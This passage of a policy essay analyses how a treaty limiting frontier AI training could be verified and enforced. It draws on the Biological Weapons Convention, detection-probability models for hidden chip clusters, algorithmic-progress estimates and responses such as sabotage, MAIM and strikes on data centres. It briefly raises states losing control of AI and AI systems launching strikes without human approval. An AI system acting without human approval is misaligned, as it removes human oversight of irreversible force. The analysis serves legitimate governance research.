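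She also warns that paying former weapons scientists to do peaceful research can preserve their ability to make weapons. After the Soviet collapse, Western-funded programmes of this kind, including one that MIRI cites as a model, often kept the scientists at their old institutes. At some of these, the important knowledge belonged to whole teams, and paying a team to keep working together on the same microbes helped to preserve it. If the finding applies to AI, governments that paid former frontier researchers to do safer work should probably avoid keeping their old teams intact.

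### The failed protocol

In 1994 the Convention's members set up a group to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement for checking compliance. According to Klotz (2019), the protocol would have allowed visits to randomly selected sites and quick investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would still miss determined cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. The talks collapsed after the rejection because they required consensus.

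The second objection is the same conflict between assurance and security that has limited nuclear inspections. Weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects. Outside experts thought some of them came close to breaking the treaty. Visits might have exposed the projects earlier, which would have helped verification but gave officials a reason to oppose it.

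The Atlantic Council disputes the first objection and cites the United Nations inspections in Iraq as a success. For four years after the 1991 war, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. Inspectors showed that it had imported far more supplies for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 it began to admit the truth. But Iraq had to let the inspectors in because it had lost the war, and even with that access they could not tell that the programme was over. Davis reported in 1999 that the inspectors had no confidence Iraq had given up the programme, and searches after the 2003 invasion found no active one.

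Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the treaty. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Most of the effort has gone into two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to organise international cooperation. The text on verification mainly sets out what future discussions might cover.

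The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement in December. The group's last session opened on December 7, with five working days left in its mandate. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reminded delegates that the treaty still gives them no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even an agreement would therefore leave the Convention without inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect that an effective system will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

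### Chips, methods and time

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that a state seeking nuclear weapons faces two barriers, getting the material and acquiring the skills, while for biological weapons only the skills are a serious barrier. Frontier AI currently has both barriers, with chips as the counterpart of nuclear material. Methods and finished models are more like microbes. They have both peaceful and forbidden uses, one copy can be used to make any number of others, and the owner can delete them before an inspection and restore them afterwards.

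AI methods are in one way easier to spread than biological ones. A written laboratory procedure leaves out much of what a scientist needs to know, while a training program is an exact set of instructions that runs nearly the same way on any chip of the same type. Engineers still need practical experience to keep a run going on thousands of chips. Acquiring this tacit knowledge would slow a new team, but probably less than it slowed Vector's virologists, who needed five years even with good teachers.

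The chip barrier also gets lower as methods improve. Matching GPT-6 Astra's training in 100 days takes about 231,000 H100s at the end of 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the number of chips needed after t years is

N = 231,000 / 3ᵗ

| Years of improvement | H100s needed | How easy they would be to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 231,000 | Very hard to hide |
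| 1 | 77,000 | Difficult to hide on one site |
| 3 | 8,600 | Just below the size satellites can reliably detect |
| 5 | 950 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 9 | 12 | Below the 16 that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered |

The trend may not last that long, and the table leaves out the experiments a project would need before its final run. Models as capable as Astra are already on sale, so the main purpose of a limit would be to prevent stronger ones. If a dangerous model takes a hundred times as much compute as Astra, each row applies about four years later. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better methods would slow the decline if governments could enforce it.

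If chips come to matter less, a limit on AI will become more like the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors would have to judge what people were doing with ordinary equipment, and would rely on declarations, interviews and defectors. The Convention did not stop the largest biological weapons programme in history, but as CBW Events notes, such weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared. One likely reason is that most armed forces had little use for them. Governments and companies have far more use for advanced AI, so a ban that depended mainly on disapproval would probably be less effective.

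Controlling chips could give governments several years to build a system that depends less on them. Governments would be unwise to sign a limit first and leave inspections for later. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention did that, and more than fifty years after it came into force, they are still negotiating what their discussions of verification should cover.

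## Would a violation be found in time, and what would follow?

A covert project becomes most dangerous when it has a finished model, so inspectors don't have to find it on the first day. They have to find it early enough for other governments to agree on what they are looking at and stop it. A limit holds against a particular violator if

time to find it + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

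If a government openly expelled its inspectors, everyone would notice at once, but the government would need very little time to train a frontier model. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it could use them all for one run, it would take about 12 days to match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. A covert project has far fewer chips and takes longer, which gives inspectors time to look for it.

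### A simple model of the race

Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a hidden project in any one year, a figure invented for illustration. The project's chance of staying hidden for T years is then 0.7ᵀ, or about 34% for three years. With today's methods, 10,000 H100s would need a little over three years for a run the size of Grok 4's, so at that detection rate, inspectors would probably catch it before it finished.

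Now suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. Two years from now, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 4 months, and inspectors would have a 12% chance of finding the project during the run.

Slow decisions reduce the chance of finding a project in time to stop it. If governments need six months to agree and act, inspectors have to find a three-year project within two and a half years, and their chance of doing so falls from 66% to 59%. For a one-year project, it falls from 30% to 16%. Governments could not stop a four-month run unless inspectors found the chips before it began.

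However, a violator who set chips aside before the agreement has to hide them during the wait too. If it waits w years before training, the whole project takes

w + 3.2 / rʷ years

where r is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. When r is 3, the quickest plan is to wait about 14 months and then train for 11. The project takes two years in all and has a 48% chance of staying hidden. The real chance could be higher, because idle chips draw no power and are harder to find than working ones.

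### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pretraining. Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold for all stages of training combined, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for the following year at about twentyfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

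The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to the models at each level. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Such lines are often fitted to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that the method has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

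Experiments on small models suggest slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a 2.1-fold gain a year. It attributes 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run. Epoch AI describes one comparison in which a modern Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute of an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a twenty-sixth in a run thirty times larger.

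For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using combinations of each year's public designs and public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Neither experiment includes gains from reinforcement learning, so both probably understate the overall rate.

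The rate that applies to a covert project depends on what it is trying to build. Matching an existing model is easier, because the project can read published work and train on the answers of stronger models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. MIRI measured this kind of catching up. A project trying to surpass every existing model would have no stronger model to learn from, so the lower estimates probably fit it better, unless researchers elsewhere kept publishing.

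Progress may also have sped up in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures for OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects a one-off jump, in which OpenAI, after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, applied two years of research at once and used computing power it had in reserve. Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, so the curve doesn't give a value for r.

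The table applies five rates to a violator with 10,000 hidden H100s and the same 30% yearly chance of detection. The last column covers a model well beyond any now on sale, one that would take 100 times as much compute as Grok 4 to train with today's methods.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Length of a Grok 4-sized run begun in two years | Quickest project for that model, and chance it stays hidden | Quickest project for a model needing 100 times as much |
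|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 9 months | 2.5 years (41%) | 8.7 years (4%) |
| 3-fold | 4 months | 2.0 years (48%) | 6.2 years (11%) |
| 10-fold | 12 days | 1.3 years (63%) | 3.3 years (31%) |
| 20-fold | 3 days | 1.1 years (68%) | 2.6 years (39%) |
| 60-fold | 8 hours | 10 months (73%) | 2.0 years (49%) |

The length of the run varies enormously from row to row, but the chance of staying hidden varies less, because the violator still has to wait for the methods to arrive. For a model like Grok 4, the dispute about rates makes a moderate difference, and few governments would take such a risk to build a model weaker than those already on sale. The dispute matters much more for a model beyond the frontier. Inspectors would almost certainly catch that project at the lowest rate, but would have only about an even chance at the highest. These figures leave out experiments, which would lengthen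 every project, and assume that the violator gets each improvement as soon as it exists.

### Keeping a threshold effective

A fixed compute threshold weakens at the same rates, and the simplest remedy is to lower it. To give the same protection after three years, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² if methods improved threefold a year, and to 10²¹ if they improved tenfold a year.

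In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that governments would also have to monitor smaller clusters. The draft's limit of 16 unregistered H100s would have to fall to a single chip after two and a half years at the threefold rate, or after 14 months at the tenfold rate. Barnett thinks controlling computing power would probably no longer work if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

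Lowering the ceiling gradually also works only if progress is gradual. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After another advance like that, regulators might not learn that the ceiling was too high until someone had already used the new method.

Restricting research would slow the decline. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would require some restriction on research, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. By contrast, a government can repair weak monitoring equipment or change its mind about admitting inspectors. If Patel and Han are right that most of the gains come from data, a rule that covered only network designs would miss most of them. The draft by Scher and colleagues also covers the selection and generation of training data, but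 inspectors would have more trouble recognising a violation there because companies also collect and clean data for permitted products.

Another remedy is to cap the world's total stock of chips, which would limit how many a violator could divert or seize and might also slow progress in methods. By the figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, improvements that do not depend on scale added up to only about a 2.6-fold gain over roughly eleven years. If that held for frontier models, developers who could not build larger runs would gain little from most new designs. This is a shaky basis for policy, though, because the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP.

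Better software would still leak to covert projects. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson proposes that lawful developers limit this by favouring methods that work only at large scale, and by fitting software so closely to their own hardware that it runs very inefficiently on anyone else's.

Companies could also limit the result of pretraining instead of the compute used. Pachocki proposes common limits based partly on loss, which a company would not cross until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Such a limit would not weaken as training methods improved, because better methods lower the loss directly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.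 Nobody can measure the loss of a hidden model, so a loss limit would help to pace companies that cooperate but would do little against a covert project.

### Starting before AI does the research

Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2040*, considers covert projects much more worrying if an agreement starts after AI systems have largely taken over AI research. In the scenario, the agreement starts about a year before AI can take over the programming, and Larsen thinks an earlier start would be even safer.

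A government that diverted chips at that late stage could use them to run a copy of an AI research staff. Its project would then depend less on published work, so ending publication would slow it less, and a ban that inspectors enforced by interviewing human researchers would have little effect on it. Suppose a ban held progress elsewhere to 2.1-fold a year, but a covert project's own AI researchers achieved tenfold. In the table, the project's chance of staying hidden until it had a model beyond the frontier would rise from 4% to 31%. With only 10,000 chips, though, the project might not sustain that rate, because its AI researchers and its experiments would compete for the chips.

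An agreement that started late would also need more intrusive inspections. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that only a few chips can run it. Once a model could do AI research well, limiting training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to check how people used existing models on small clusters.

How soon this will matter is uncertain. The American think tank IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while METR projects in a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of the research tasks by 2032.

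### Responses to a proven violation

Discovering a violation deters nobody if governments do nothing about it. In the earlier game between two countries, the chance of punishment had to exceed 63% to deter a violation. If other governments would act on only 70% of the violations discovered in time, inspectors would have to discover 89% of all violations in time. If governments would act on only half, even perfect inspection would not deter a violator.

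Under the definitions in MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. This is meant to make action more likely, because an accused government could dispute the facts but could not claim a harmless purpose. The parties would also commit to a process for settling disputes, to reduce the risk that someone acted on a mistake. That process takes time, and a violator could prolong it by arguing about the evidence.

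**Cutting off chips** is the easiest response to justify, and it would work best against Russia and North Korea, which cannot make competitive chips. But it leaves a violator with the chips it already has. A project with 100,000 hidden H100s could still finish a run the size of Grok 4's in four months. An embargo would do more against a project with years to go, because failed chips would be hard to replace.

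Sanctions and visa bans are also slow. North Korea built nuclear weapons under sanctions, and Iran kept enriching uranium under them. Such penalties could still persuade a government that wanted trade more than it wanted the model. Threatening them might also deter a violation better than imposing them would stop one already under way.

Sabotage could be faster. A state might corrupt the training data, break into the software that runs the cluster, or damage the cluster's power supply. It could act before it had publishable evidence, and both sides could avoid a public confrontation. But the saboteur would have to know where the project was, and the violator might need only days or weeks to repair the damage and resume from a saved copy of the partly trained model.

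**Military force** could destroy a cluster, but leaders might be unwilling to use it. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be worried enough to act against a violator. This argument applies better to the leaders who sign an agreement than to their successors, who may be less worried.

The remaining response is for a country to resume its own development. A country with 5 million H100-equivalents in declared data centres could repeat an Astra-sized run in under five days, while 100,000 hidden chips would need about eight months. The threat to overtake a violator is therefore very credible as long as the violator's hidden project is small and its methods are not far ahead. But carrying out the threat would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so it protects a country against losing the race but not against the winner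 losing control of its AI.

All these responses work much better before the model is finished. Barnett notes that training usually leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all. Even if a violator surrendered its chips and erased the model as promised, other governments would have to keep watching for copies indefinitely.

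### Threatening data centres in advance

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone. Other states therefore have reason to threaten any project that comes close, with anything from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected such a response would have less reason to race. They think the world is already approaching this kind of standoff.

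MAIM has the advantage that states can threaten sabotage without trusting each other or admitting inspectors. But a state can only attack a project it has found, so the proposal would work better against large, visible data centres than against hidden clusters. It also gives governments a reason to hide, bury and disperse their chips, which would make any later count harder.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state that fears an attack could deter one. The state can harden and conceal its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology. Threatening to retaliate is a weak deterrent to covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. This makes sabotage more tempting, which helps MAIM, but it also means that an ordinary hardware failure could look like an attack.

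MAIM also depends on states agreeing roughly when a project has gone too far. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. A treaty with declared thresholds would reduce this problem, because it is easier to recognise a violation than to judge whether a rival is getting close to superintelligence.

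Plan A puts the threat into such a treaty. Zvi Mowshowitz describes its "mutually assured compute destruction" as a version of MAIM. America's data centres would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so a country that broke the treaty, even on hidden chips at home, could lose its declared chips abroad.

The plan's own numbers support Davidson's objection that the victim of a violation might prefer not to strike. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's active AI computing power and China 20%. Each country would also store some chips out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. The Forethought essay puts these shares at 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If America cheated and both sides then destroyed each other's data centres, China would fall further behind, from about half of America's computing power to a tenth.

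Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the strike without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be almost 10%.

Another difficulty is that a third power might catch up. If Europe's data centres were split between sites within American reach and sites within Chinese reach, neither the United States nor China could disable them all by itself, and each would have to trust its rival to help.

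The host countries might not cooperate either. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign states with their own interests. He also argues that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make anyone safer. Canada would have to accept that its closest ally might one day bomb sites on its territory. It could demand a lot in return, or refuse.

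### If the violator has nuclear weapons

Countries whose nuclear sites were bombed to stop a weapons programme, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran, did not have nuclear weapons. China, Russia and North Korea do. An air strike on a data centre in China would risk nuclear war, and experts might still be disputing how dangerous the targeted project was, so a Chinese government could reasonably doubt that anyone would order the strike.

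Plan A's foreign data centres partly avoid this problem, since the United States could destroy Chinese chips in Canada without attacking Chinese territory. But a hidden cluster in China would survive. If it already held a strong enough model, its owner might accept losing everything else.

Nuclear weapons also protect the other side. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that even a huge advantage in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power. If he is right, the United States and China could each avoid conquest even if the other broke the limits, so they would have less need to respond to a violation with force. This would do little to protect countries without nuclear weapons, and nothing against an AI that its makers cannot control. Mueller points out that leaders may also act on what they fear rather than on what is technically possible.

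The realistic responses to a nuclear-armed violator, then, are an embargo, sanctions, sabotage and a resumed race. China has a great deal of trade and declared computing power to lose, while North Korea has little of either and is already under heavy sanctions. Other governments would have their best chance of stopping a North Korean project before the chips reached the country.
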